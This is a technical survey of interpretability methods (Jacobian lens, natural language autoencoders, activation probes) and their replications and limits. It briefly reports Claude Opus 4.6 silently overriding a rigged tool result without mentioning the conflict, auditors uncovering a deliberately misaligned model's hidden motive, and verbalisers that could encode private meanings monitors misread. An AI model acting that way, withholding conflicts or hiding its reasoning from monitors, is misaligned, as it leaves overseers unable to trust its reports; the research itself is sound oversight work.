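Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not always use the representation of a fact that the J-lens decodes, even when its task depends on that fact. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish without naming the language. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens at similar rates whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. Replacing the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

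A model can also compute something that the J-lens doesn't show. To continue a text with lines of fixed width, the model has to keep track of how many characters each line contains. No numbers appeared in the J-lens during this task, although the model broke its lines in about the right place. When the researchers asked the model for the number of characters, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer.

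The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to write. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while accuracy on sentiment classification and multiple-choice factual questions changed little. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once, probably because the written steps held the intermediate results. A lens applied only to the final answer position may therefore show little of interest when the model has written out its reasoning.

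### Repeating the work on open-weight models

All the swap results so far come from Claude, whose weights are not public. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia tried to reproduce them on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B, using an advance draft of the research. They fitted their lens on 25 passages of 128 tokens.

Each prompt needs one backward pass (a run that calculates derivatives) for every number in the final state, so the computation grows with the number of prompts multiplied by the width of the residual stream. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* lists this model's width as 5,120. The 25 prompts therefore took 25 × 5,120 = 128,000 backward passes, which software can run in batches, compared with about 5.1 million for the 1,000 prompts that Gurnee and colleagues used. Using fewer prompts reduces quality only a little. On Sonnet 4.5, a lens fitted on ten prompts already beat the logit lens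 and the tuned lens. Nanda's group also fitted a lens for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which is larger than any model with a publicly released lens. Fitting it on four prompts took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs, and the lens seemed to do reasonably well, though they did not check it closely.

The results on Qwen 3.6 27B were mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Change what the model reports after it is told to think of an item | Weak but positive effect |
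| Make a concept appear in the lens by instruction | Moderate success |
| Find distinct bands of layers | Similar pattern, with four or five less clearly separated bands |
| Read and swap intermediates in translation | Reproduced |
| Read intermediates in text with typing errors | Reproduced |
| Read the concept that a passage suggests | Low scores, but related words ranked well above others |
| Swap intermediates in two-step factual questions | Some effect, but swapping the answer worked better |
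| Rhyme planning and arithmetic | Not reproduced |

The two-step questions are the most important of these for tracing reasoning. Swapping the intermediate pushed Qwen towards the new answer. The researchers first read this as a weak success, but swapping the answer directly had a consistently larger effect. On some prompts Nanda inspected, the two swaps were about equally effective. He suspects that the questions were too easy and relied on pairs like France and Paris, whose representations are closely related.

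The timing check ruled out this explanation for Sonnet 4.5, but it remains possible for Qwen, so the Qwen swaps don't establish that the model reached its answers through the intermediate. Anyone who repeats the experiment on another open-weight model should include the answer swap as a control, because an intermediate swap can succeed whether or not the model reaches its answer through the intermediate.

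Nanda suggests that mistakes in the setup or a weaker model may explain the failures on rhyme and arithmetic. Model size may matter more generally. The forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a failure on GPT-2, which is far smaller and older than Qwen 3.6. However, the Jacobian lens has decoded the unspoken concept of a spider in Gemma 3 4B and in the Qwen model that Neuronpedia uses for its demonstration. These readings involved no interventions, so they show only that the concept is decodable.

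Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as 什么意思 ("what meaning"). Nanda's group also found that these tokens tended to appear in the lens after ambiguous text, including crossword clues, puns and a line break that turned an ordinary sentence into verse. The Claude experiments had not found this. When the researchers steered Qwen away from these tokens, it recognised puns and wordplay less often. Asked about the line "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the steered model praised the nutritional value of eggs. However, removing the vectors without pushing in the opposite direction had little effect, and steering can impair a model in ways unrelated to the concept. Nanda regards the result as preliminary. If it holds up, a lens can sometimes reveal which operation a model is about to perform, as well as the values it operates on.

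### Where lens readings fail

A J-lens can only be used to identify concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection", the trick of hiding instructions in text that a model will read, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. Many models split numbers into single digits, so their J-lenses have no vector for 42 and the arithmetic experiment cannot work in its original form. Gurnee and colleagues have developed vectors for longer phrases but expect others can improve on them.

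The list of words also doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other. A reading with "spider", "legs" and "eight" could mean that the model worked out that spiders have eight legs, or only that it was associating words on a theme. Gurnee and colleagues found plenty of association when they gave Sonnet 4.5 lists of words. After the single word "shark", the readings included "whale", "ocean" and "submarine". After a few animals, they included many of the animals still to come in the list. A word in the reading may therefore reflect a general topic that the model represents through many neighbouring words.

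Some readings make no sense, even in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these come from noise in the average, concepts without a one-word name, or real content that people fail to recognise. Nanda also expects many false positives and would like data on how frequent they are. He thinks the lens is a good way to form hypotheses about a model's behavior but a less reliable way to confirm them. Errors matter more in interventions than in readings, because a swap or a steering vector also adds any noise the direction contains.

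In roughly the first third of the network, the J-lens returns mostly noise. Either the model has not yet formed concepts it could put into words, or the lens cannot read them because its average derivative poorly approximates many non-linear layers. An experiment that did not use the lens provides some evidence that the boundary is not purely an artefact. Gurnee and colleagues fed Sonnet 4.5 blends of two country names, made by mixing the vectors the model looks up for each name, and measured how close each layer's activation was to the one for either country alone. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From a depth of about 38, where readable words begin to appear, it jumped from one country to the other at a threshold. Early layers may still contain concepts in a form that the lens misses.

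### What the average favours

An average of many matrices need not resemble any one of them, so it isn't obvious what a J-lens should find. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out an answer. They consider a small push to the activation along some direction v, and follow its effect on the final layer at later positions and in many contexts. The strength with which the lens responds to v is the product of three quantities:

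‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_lag(v) · ρ_context(v)

- a(v) is the average size of the effect, whatever its direction.
- ρ_lag(v) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the effects at different later positions agree with each other within one context.
- ρ_context(v) also runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the effects agree across contexts.

The formula follows from the order of averaging. Suppose a push moves the final state by +1 at one later position and by −1 at the next. The average size of the effect is 1, but the average effect is 0, so ρ_lag is 0 and the lens doesn't respond. The effects also cancel if the push has one effect in half of all contexts and the opposite effect in the other half.

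The J-lens therefore favours information that has large, steady effects and that the model processes the same way everywhere. This includes the topic of a document but not the part of speech of the current word, which changes with every token. The theory also explains how J-space can matter so much while accounting for so little of the activation. None of the three quantities depends on how much the activation varies along v, so a direction can strongly and consistently influence the output even if the activation rarely moves far along it.

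Ostrow and colleagues checked the account on four open-weight models. The directions the J-lens ranked highest scored higher on all three quantities than random directions did, and all three declined steadily down the ranking. In a more direct test, they trained small transformers to track three hidden variables, each moving around a ring of possible states. They could make a variable persist for longer, rotate faster, or depend more on context. The lens ranked the variables largely in the order the theory predicted. They used only one dataset and one layer of each open-weight model, so the results give little evidence of how the preferences change with depth.

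This means the lens could miss values that are essential to a model's reasoning. A value that the model needs only briefly, or whose meaning changes from problem to problem, could determine the answer and still have low coherence. A carried digit in a long sum might be an example. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of modified lenses that pick out effects that alternate from token to token, and in the small transformers these lenses found the faster variables. If they also work on large models, they could recover some of the effects that the standard average cancels.

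*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) examines the pairs of positions that go into the average. The derivatives are largest between nearby positions, and at a few positions that have strong links to many others. Most pairs contribute little, so the paper proposes treating them as noise and building the lens only from the pairs with the largest derivatives. That could sharpen the readings, but it would give even less weight to weak influences spread over a long text, which may matter when a model reasons over thousands of tokens.

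### The global workspace as a claim about function

Gurnee and colleagues interpret J-space through global workspace theory, an account of consciousness that originated with the psychologist Bernard Baars. In this theory, the brain has many specialised systems working in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a limited-capacity store that they can all read. Gurnee and colleagues propose that J-space plays a similar role in a language model, and explicitly leave aside whether the model has any subjective experience.

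The proposal about what J-space does is supported by evidence that the same vector often works for several purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such functions, though, the swap succeeded on only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength, and it worked far better for countries than for number words. The model's weights also seem to favour J-space. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of attention heads that best copy J-lens vectors from one position to another. Disabling these heads reduced how often the model could report a concept inserted into its activations from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads caused no reduction.

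Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, accept that some representations are unusually available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single system. The J-lens selects directions by their influence on what the model writes, so we should expect them to have wide effects even if they have little else in common. For example, representations useful for arithmetic and representations useful for fiction might reach the output by separate routes. Workspace theory also requires separate specialised modules, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found any.

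The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, are more favourable and call the finding a landmark, but they too point out differences between the model and the brain. Within a forward pass, the model has none of the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain. The estimate of about 25 active vectors also exceeds the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory, although many of those vectors may be aspects of one idea. When the researchers gave the model lists of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the readings at once, and only one or two in any single layer.

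Nanda finds the evidence for a working memory within the forward pass persuasive but gives no firm opinion on the comparison with the brain. Tracing a model's reasoning requires only that the working memory exist. Gurnee and colleagues have not identified how a concept gets into this memory. Until someone does, a lens can show that "switch" was present and "repeat" was not, but it can't show whether the two competed.

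## Translating activations into sentences

Several methods have a language model describe an activation in prose. Unlike the word lists that a lens returns, a sentence can state how concepts relate to each other. But a language model can write sensible prose while using very little information from the activation.

### Asking a model about an activation

Two methods from 2024, SelfIE and Patchscopes, need no extra training. A researcher saves an activation from one run, writes a second prompt such as "The name of the city is", and inserts the activation into the model while it processes that prompt. The researcher then reads the model's continuation as a description of the activation. LatentQA trains a model on activations paired with questions and answers. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) widened the range of training tasks so that one model could answer free-form questions about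 activations from different layers.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) showed that good answers don't necessarily come from the activation. On factual questions from earlier evaluations of these methods, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% when it read just the text and the question. A version trained with LatentQA, which read activations instead of the text, also averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%.

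Li and colleagues then trained a target model on biographies of invented people, but did not train the verbaliser (the model that writes the description) on them. The LatentQA verbaliser gave the right country of origin for 72% of people whose names matched their countries, but for only 3% after the researchers shuffled the attributes, so it had apparently relied on the names. In the reverse test, they trained only the verbaliser on the facts. A faithful translation would have contained none of them, yet the verbaliser got people's favourite foods right 45% of the time.

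The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted the scores of such question-answering models by around 10%. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training recipe to reduce invented and vague answers. This made the models more convenient to use but only marginally more capable.

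### How a natural language autoencoder works

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do without the question. They pair a verbaliser with a reconstructor, and one round goes as follows:

1. The target model processes some text, and the program saves an activation h from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network. It scales h to length 1.
2. The verbaliser is a full copy of the target model with a fixed prompt. A rescaled version of h takes the place of one token's vector in that prompt, and the verbaliser writes a description z of four or five short snippets.
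3. The reconstructor is another copy of the target, cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads only z, and a learned linear map turns its final state into an estimate of h.

Training tries to minimise the squared distance between the original and the estimate, where AR is the activation reconstructor:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because it affects the loss through a choice of words, which isn't differentiable. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and descriptions with smaller reconstruction errors get higher rewards. The update then makes the better descriptions in each group more likely.

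This loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable English, and in some early runs without a warm start, they became garbled even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both halves of the NLA on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and lists the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. During reinforcement learning, they also penalise the verbaliser for drifting far from its initial writing style.

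### What variance explained measures

The usual score for an NLA is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). With h̄ for the average activation,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means it is perfect. The warm start reaches about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished Claude NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports an outside run of the public checkpoints on held-out text that scored 0.712, so the remaining error was about 29% of the error from guessing the average.

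A high FVE shows that the description carries information about the activation in a form this particular reconstructor can use, but the missing part may still matter. In the Claude models that Gurnee and colleagues studied with the Jacobian lens, a small share of the activation's variation carried most of the effect of intermediate results that the models did not write out. An NLA could miss that share completely and still reach the scores above.

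The score also doesn't show that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves this with a simple construction. If the verbaliser swapped "odd" and "even" in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back, the reconstructions and the FVE would stay the same, but a human reader would get every claim about odd and even numbers wrong. The NLAs tested so far don't seem to rely heavily on such private codes. In the Claude versions, paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their snippets or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly.

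The reward can also ignore useful information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, consider all the activations that fit a given description, and write μ for their average. Because h and the estimate both have length 1, the lowest expected loss is

2 − 2‖μ‖

If the activation h is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, the description "east or west" rules out half of the options but leaves the average at zero. The best possible loss stays at 2, so training does not reward the verbaliser for this correct description. Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to remove the noise. This kept most of the gains in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

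### Useful descriptions with mostly unsupported claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions from three Claude models let a reader recover known facts, such as properties of the input text. Scores rose as reconstruction improved, but sometimes only slightly. On the classification tasks, for example, the Opus 4.6 version went from 83% to 86%. A model that could read the full input would probably do well on all of these tests, so the results are useful for comparing NLAs with each other but don't show that reading activations adds anything.

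Lek and colleagues ran similar tests on the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models. One judge model saw only the description and answered questions about the source text or picked the true continuation from ten candidates. Another split the description into claims and checked each against the source text.

| Target model | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation picked from ten | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
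|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The last column counts a claim as unsupported if the text doesn't imply it, even if the claim correctly reports something the model computed, so it may overstate the error rate. But many of the claims are invented. Given a sentence about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, the Qwen verbaliser produced three different names, all wrong.

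Denamganaï's results help explain how descriptions can be both useful and unreliable. For each of about 95 conversations, a model wrote a short true account and up to eight versions with one or two details changed. A judge reading the NLA description could usually tell which conversation an account belonged to, but was much worse at telling the true account from the altered versions. On this second task, the judge scored 12% for Qwen2.5 7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B, where 0% is its score with a description of some other conversation and 100% is a perfect score. With the transcript, it scored at least 92%. Some of the details may be missing from the activation itself, since a general-purpose probe on it did not do much better than the judge did with the description.

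### Can the verbaliser simply make things up?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction wrongly rewards sentences for identifying an activation rather than explaining it. The reconstructor needs enough information to identify the activation, but a sentence can provide that while misdescribing the activation's role in the computation, just as a street address identifies a factory without revealing what it makes.

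The most direct evidence for this comes from Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5 7B that differed only in the warm start. For one, they told Claude to write warm-start statements that were related to the text but false. After the warm start, this NLA had an FVE of 0.33, against 0.61 for the normal one. Reinforcement learning then nearly closed the gap, raising the FVEs to 0.68 and 0.70. But a judge found only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible, against 7.6% of the normal one's.

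Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. A few true details may carry most of the information, especially the final token, which Claude usually quoted correctly even when told to make things up. An NLA trained only on the closing paragraph about that token reached an FVE of 0.67. Alternatively, the false claims may vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode. In both cases, the reconstruction score does little to help a reader decide which sentences to believe.

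More training may not solve the problem. In the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open-weight models, and in all three, an index combining unsupported claims and poor writing rose with the FVE (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had earlier found a roughly constant rate of false claims in the Claude versions. They also found that deleting a true claim damaged reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were true.

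Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made the descriptions more accurate by having a judge model reward true claims and penalise false ones during a short final phase of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge can check only claims about the text, so this training does not directly ensure that claims about the model's internal reasoning are accurate.

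### Information that the text doesn't state

If verbalisers only guessed from context, they should fail when the context doesn't contain the answer. One test uses models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, across twelve such models, the descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. The verbalisers had trained only on the original models, so they had not already learned the secrets. A verbaliser might still guess "moon" from hints about the night sky. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had the verbaliser describe the difference. The subtraction should remove much of what both models take from the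 text, but the verbaliser still recovered the word for most of the models.

Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions can also reveal things a model can't report when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text.

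Evidence that NLAs reveal steps of reasoning is weaker. In another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen3-8B had to answer mathematics problems immediately, and the NLA described the activation just before the answer. A judge then checked whether the description named a technique that would fit the problem and the answer. Descriptions did so more often early in training than later, even though reconstruction kept improving, probably because naming the technique contributes little to reconstruction. The criterion is also generous, because a verbaliser that had recovered the problem could pass by naming a suitable technique the model never used.

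Denamganaï tested whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B answered multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, once with the hint and once without it, to show whether the hint changed their answers. Given the activations from one case where the hint had changed the answer and one where it hadn't, a linear probe told them apart 72–73% of the time for Qwen and 76–87% for Gemma, where chance is 50%. Yet none of the 465 Qwen descriptions or 630 Gemma descriptions mentioned a hint. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, jaisood's audit of two released NLAs, found that they could describe an influence but likewise did not report whether it had changed the outcome.

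When a model writes out its reasoning, a description of its activations is worth producing only if it adds information to that text. Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave a predictor model a transcript and asked whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behavior. The predictor could consult an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. According to Bazzani and Mossing, the predictor did no better with any of these tools than with the transcript alone. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) adds that a method that reconstructs activations better does not necessarily reconstruct behavior better.

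### Checking descriptions by other means

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also use evidence other than reconstruction. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and referred back to it instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph then showed that an "ends in 91" feature, already active before the tool call, outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output.

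In another case, early versions of the model answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Anthropic also reported that auditors without access to the training data found a deliberately misaligned model's hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts with NLAs, compared with under 3% with other tools.

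The researchers also turned edited descriptions into interventions. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference:

Δ = AR(edited z) − AR(original z)

They then added this direction to the original activation, scaled to a chosen strength α:

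h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The planned rhyme changed about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. This isn't strong evidence that the verbaliser's description of a plan was correct, because a direction built from text about mice might make a model write "mouse" whether or not it had planned to write "rabbit".

A second experiment avoids that problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the resulting difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit had changed only that word. Steering in a random direction worked less well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same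 steering would also work on a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a certain output. The result supports a causal link between the state and the choice, but it doesn't establish what the state is. The behavior was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

### From a description to a hypothesis

A description supports a hypothesis about an intermediate state, such as "the model has already computed 42 at this token". A researcher can do some quick checks before testing the hypothesis. If 42 appears earlier in the text, the verbaliser may have copied it. If descriptions of neighbouring tokens also mention 42, the claim deserves more weight, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that recurring claims were more often true. If the number has its own token, a Jacobian lens can provide a second reading that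 takes less compute, and it can't compose a plausible story.

To show that the model used the number 42, the researcher still needs an intervention, preferably with a direction that doesn't come from the NLA's own reconstructor. Denamganaï's experiment with hints shows that it is worth looking for the number by other means even if the description doesn't mention it.

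## Training probes on the states of a reasoning model

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one property from a model's activations. It can detect only that property, whereas a lens or a natural language autoencoder can reveal things researchers weren't looking for. But a probe's output is a number that researchers can score against the truth, and a simple probe takes little enough compute to run on every token of a long chain of thought.

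### From a trace to a trained probe

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, wanted to know whether activations show that an intermediate answer is correct. They built their probes as follows:

1. They split each reasoning trace at blank lines and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively", since these often introduce another attempt.
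2. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the answer from each chunk and compared it with the true one. Chunks without an answer joined a neighbour that had one.
3. For each chunk, they saved the final layer's activation at the last token.
4. They trained the probe on 80% of these examples and used the other 20% to choose settings such as its size.
5. They tested it on questions that had played no part in training.

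Other papers split traces differently. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) treats every sentence of a reasoning model's trace as one step. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) merges paragraphs until each step has at least 400 tokens.

The final layer is a convenient choice but not always the best. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tried every second or fourth layer and found that performance levelled off around the middle of the network. They set aside 10,000 questions for choosing the layer. Choosing it on the test questions would have inflated the result, because the layer that scores highest on a set of questions does so partly by chance.

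The training and test sets should also contain different questions, not just different steps. Two attempts at the same question share its text and difficulty, so a probe trained on one attempt can detect the question in the other.

Most of the studies below report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

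### Three kinds of probe

Let h be an activation and y its label, with y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The difference-of-means probe averages the activations in each group, giving μ₁ and μ₀, and measures how far a new activation lies along the line between the two averages:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

score(h) = w · (h − m) / ‖w‖, where m = (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2

A positive score puts the activation on the "correct" side of the midpoint m.

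Suppose activations had only two numbers. Two correct answers have activations (4, 5) and (6, 3), and two wrong ones have (0, 2) and (2, 0). Then

μ₁ = (5, 4), μ₀ = (1, 1), w = (4, 3), ‖w‖ = 5, m = (3, 2.5)

A new activation at (4, 2) differs from m by (1, −0.5), so its score is (4 × 1 + 3 × (−0.5)) / 5 = 0.5, and the probe predicts that the answer is correct. An activation at (2, 3) scores −0.5, so the probe predicts that the answer is wrong.

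The method uses only averages. Suppose the second number also depends on something irrelevant, such as the length of the answer, and so varies widely within both groups. A correct answer at (5, −1) would then score (4 × 2 + 3 × (−3.5)) / 5 = −0.5, and the probe would classify it as incorrect, although the first number alone clearly indicates that it is correct.

Logistic regression can learn to give the unreliable number less weight. It turns a weighted sum into a probability,

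p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

and training adjusts w and b to minimise

average of [−y log p(h) − (1 − y) log(1 − p(h))] + λ‖w‖²

The first part penalises confident mistakes. The second discourages large weights, which matters because an activation may contain thousands of numbers and the dataset only hundreds of examples.

Both probes read a single vector. An attention probe reads all the activations h₁, h₂, … in a stretch of text and learns which tokens to look at. In the version that *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, a trained vector q scores each token, and the scores become weights in the same way as in the model's own attention heads:

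aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σᵤ exp(q · hᵤ)

The probe then applies logistic regression to the weighted average Σₜ aₜhₜ.

Difference of means works well when labels are scarce. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from as few as 160 questions, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of about 48,500. Logistic regression suits larger datasets and uses that need a probability. An attention probe suits long traces where the evidence could be anywhere, but it has more parameters to learn, and its attention weights show only which tokens the probe relied on, not which tokens the model used.

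Simpler ways of combining tokens often work too. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains that averaging dilutes a signal that appears in only a few tokens, while taking the maximum preserves it but is more sensitive to outliers. It is safest to use a probe on the kind of position it was trained for. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), probes fitted at the last token did worse in every comparison when the researchers applied them to all tokens and took the maximum.

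### Question, value or choice

Suppose a model has to solve "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". A probe could predict several things about this problem:

- a property of the question, such as that it takes two additions, which is the same on every attempt
- the value of an intermediate result, B = 5
- the model's final choice, meaning the number it will go on to write for A. If the model is about to write 7, a probe for the final choice should predict 7, although the right answer is 6.

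Correctness probes predict whether the model's final choice will be correct, but not what that choice will be. They can also score well by detecting only how hard the question is, since models usually get hard questions wrong. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model has settled on an answer. Testing for that requires a probe that predicts the choice itself, such as the one Esakkiraja and colleagues trained to predict whether a model would call a tool.

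### Predicting success from the question and the first few tokens

A model's activations contain information about a question's difficulty before the model writes anything. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a difference-of-means probe on the last token of trivia questions, and it predicted whether the model would answer correctly. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that linear probes beat predictions based on word frequencies and question length. The probes' predictions for GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model, got worse as the researchers raised its reasoning level, perhaps because the outcome then depended more on the reasoning itself. *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (2026) uses such a probe to decide how many attempts a model should make at each question.

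Even when a probe can read difficulty from a model's activations, that information may not influence how the model works. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) pushed a Qwen model's activations along the difficulty direction, which changed the probe's reading in later layers but not the length of the reasoning.

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) used the first tokens of a model's reasoning to predict whether its eventual answer would be correct. David gave Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 1,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, half easy and half hard. At fixed points from 4 to 512 tokens into the reply, a logistic regression made this prediction from the final layer's activations at the last four tokens, compressed to at most 128 numbers. After four tokens its AUROC was already 0.84, compared with 0.59 for a baseline that used the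 length so far and the model's uncertainty about the next token.

David concludes that models assess their own chances almost immediately, but problem difficulty could account for much of this result. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. At those rates, 73% of its correct answers came from the easy half and 82% of its wrong answers from the hard half. A rule that used only which half a problem came from would rank a correct answer above a wrong one about 60% of the time and tie them about 36% of the time, for an AUROC of about 0.78 (0.60 + 0.36/2). Within each half, David's probe scored lower after four tokens, at 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones.

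Probe results from later in a trace are also hard to compare with earlier ones, because easy problems finish sooner and drop out. Only 566 of the 1,500 traces were still running at 512 tokens, and most of these remaining traces led to wrong answers. The probe's overall performance fell as the traces got longer, but it was much more stable within each difficulty group. David therefore attributes the fall to the change in which problems remained, not to a loss of information in the activations. A graph of probe accuracy over time is easier to interpret if it follows the same problems throughout.

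In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) used 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each problem to separate the problem's difficulty from the progress of an attempt. After four tokens, a close copy of David's probe had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems but 0.496, about chance, between attempts at the same problem. The early signal was almost entirely about the problem. Bulut also found a small signal about individual attempts, mostly in three problems that the model rarely failed.

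### Values that appear as the model writes

To find out when a model computes an intermediate result, researchers need a probe that reads the result's value. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, trained such probes on arithmetic problems like the one with A and B above, using only single-digit values. (An earlier version circulated as the "think-to-talk" study.) They trained a separate linear probe for each combination of token position, layer and variable to predict the digit, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 others for testing. No equation appeared in both sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorising that "2 + 3" goes with 5.

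They recorded the first position at which any layer's probe was more than 90% accurate. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results on this type of problem were:

| Variable | Best accuracy while the model reads the problem | Best accuracy while it writes the steps |
|---|---|---|
| B (one addition) | 50.5% | 100% |
| A (two additions) | 17.9% | at least 97% |

Probes could read the value of B a few tokens before the model wrote it down, and the value of A only later. The pattern held in nine models of 3 to 34 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Yi and Mistral families. When Kudo and colleagues added a variable C that the answer didn't depend on, no probe read its value with more than 44% accuracy. The models apparently did not fully compute C, or at least did not store it in a form that a linear probe could read.

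These readings support the view that the models worked out A while writing the steps, as do the researchers' patching experiments. However, the setting favours that result, because the models were ordinary instruction-following or base models, not reasoning models, and the prompt included three worked examples showing which steps to write and in what order. The 50.5% for B also suggests that some of the calculation begins while the model reads the problem, even if it rarely reaches the 90% threshold.

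The same approach works for intermediate states other than numbers. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trains logistic regressions on the last token of each step to read how many brackets are still open, whether a statement is true, or which arithmetic operation the step uses.

### Correctness of intermediate answers

Zhang and colleagues tested their correctness probes on six open-weight reasoning models, five of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The probes were small neural networks, but the best version often had no hidden layer, making it a logistic regression. The AUROC was above 0.7 in nearly every case. It exceeded 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME, a harder mathematics contest, though that test covered only 104 chunks from 25 problems.

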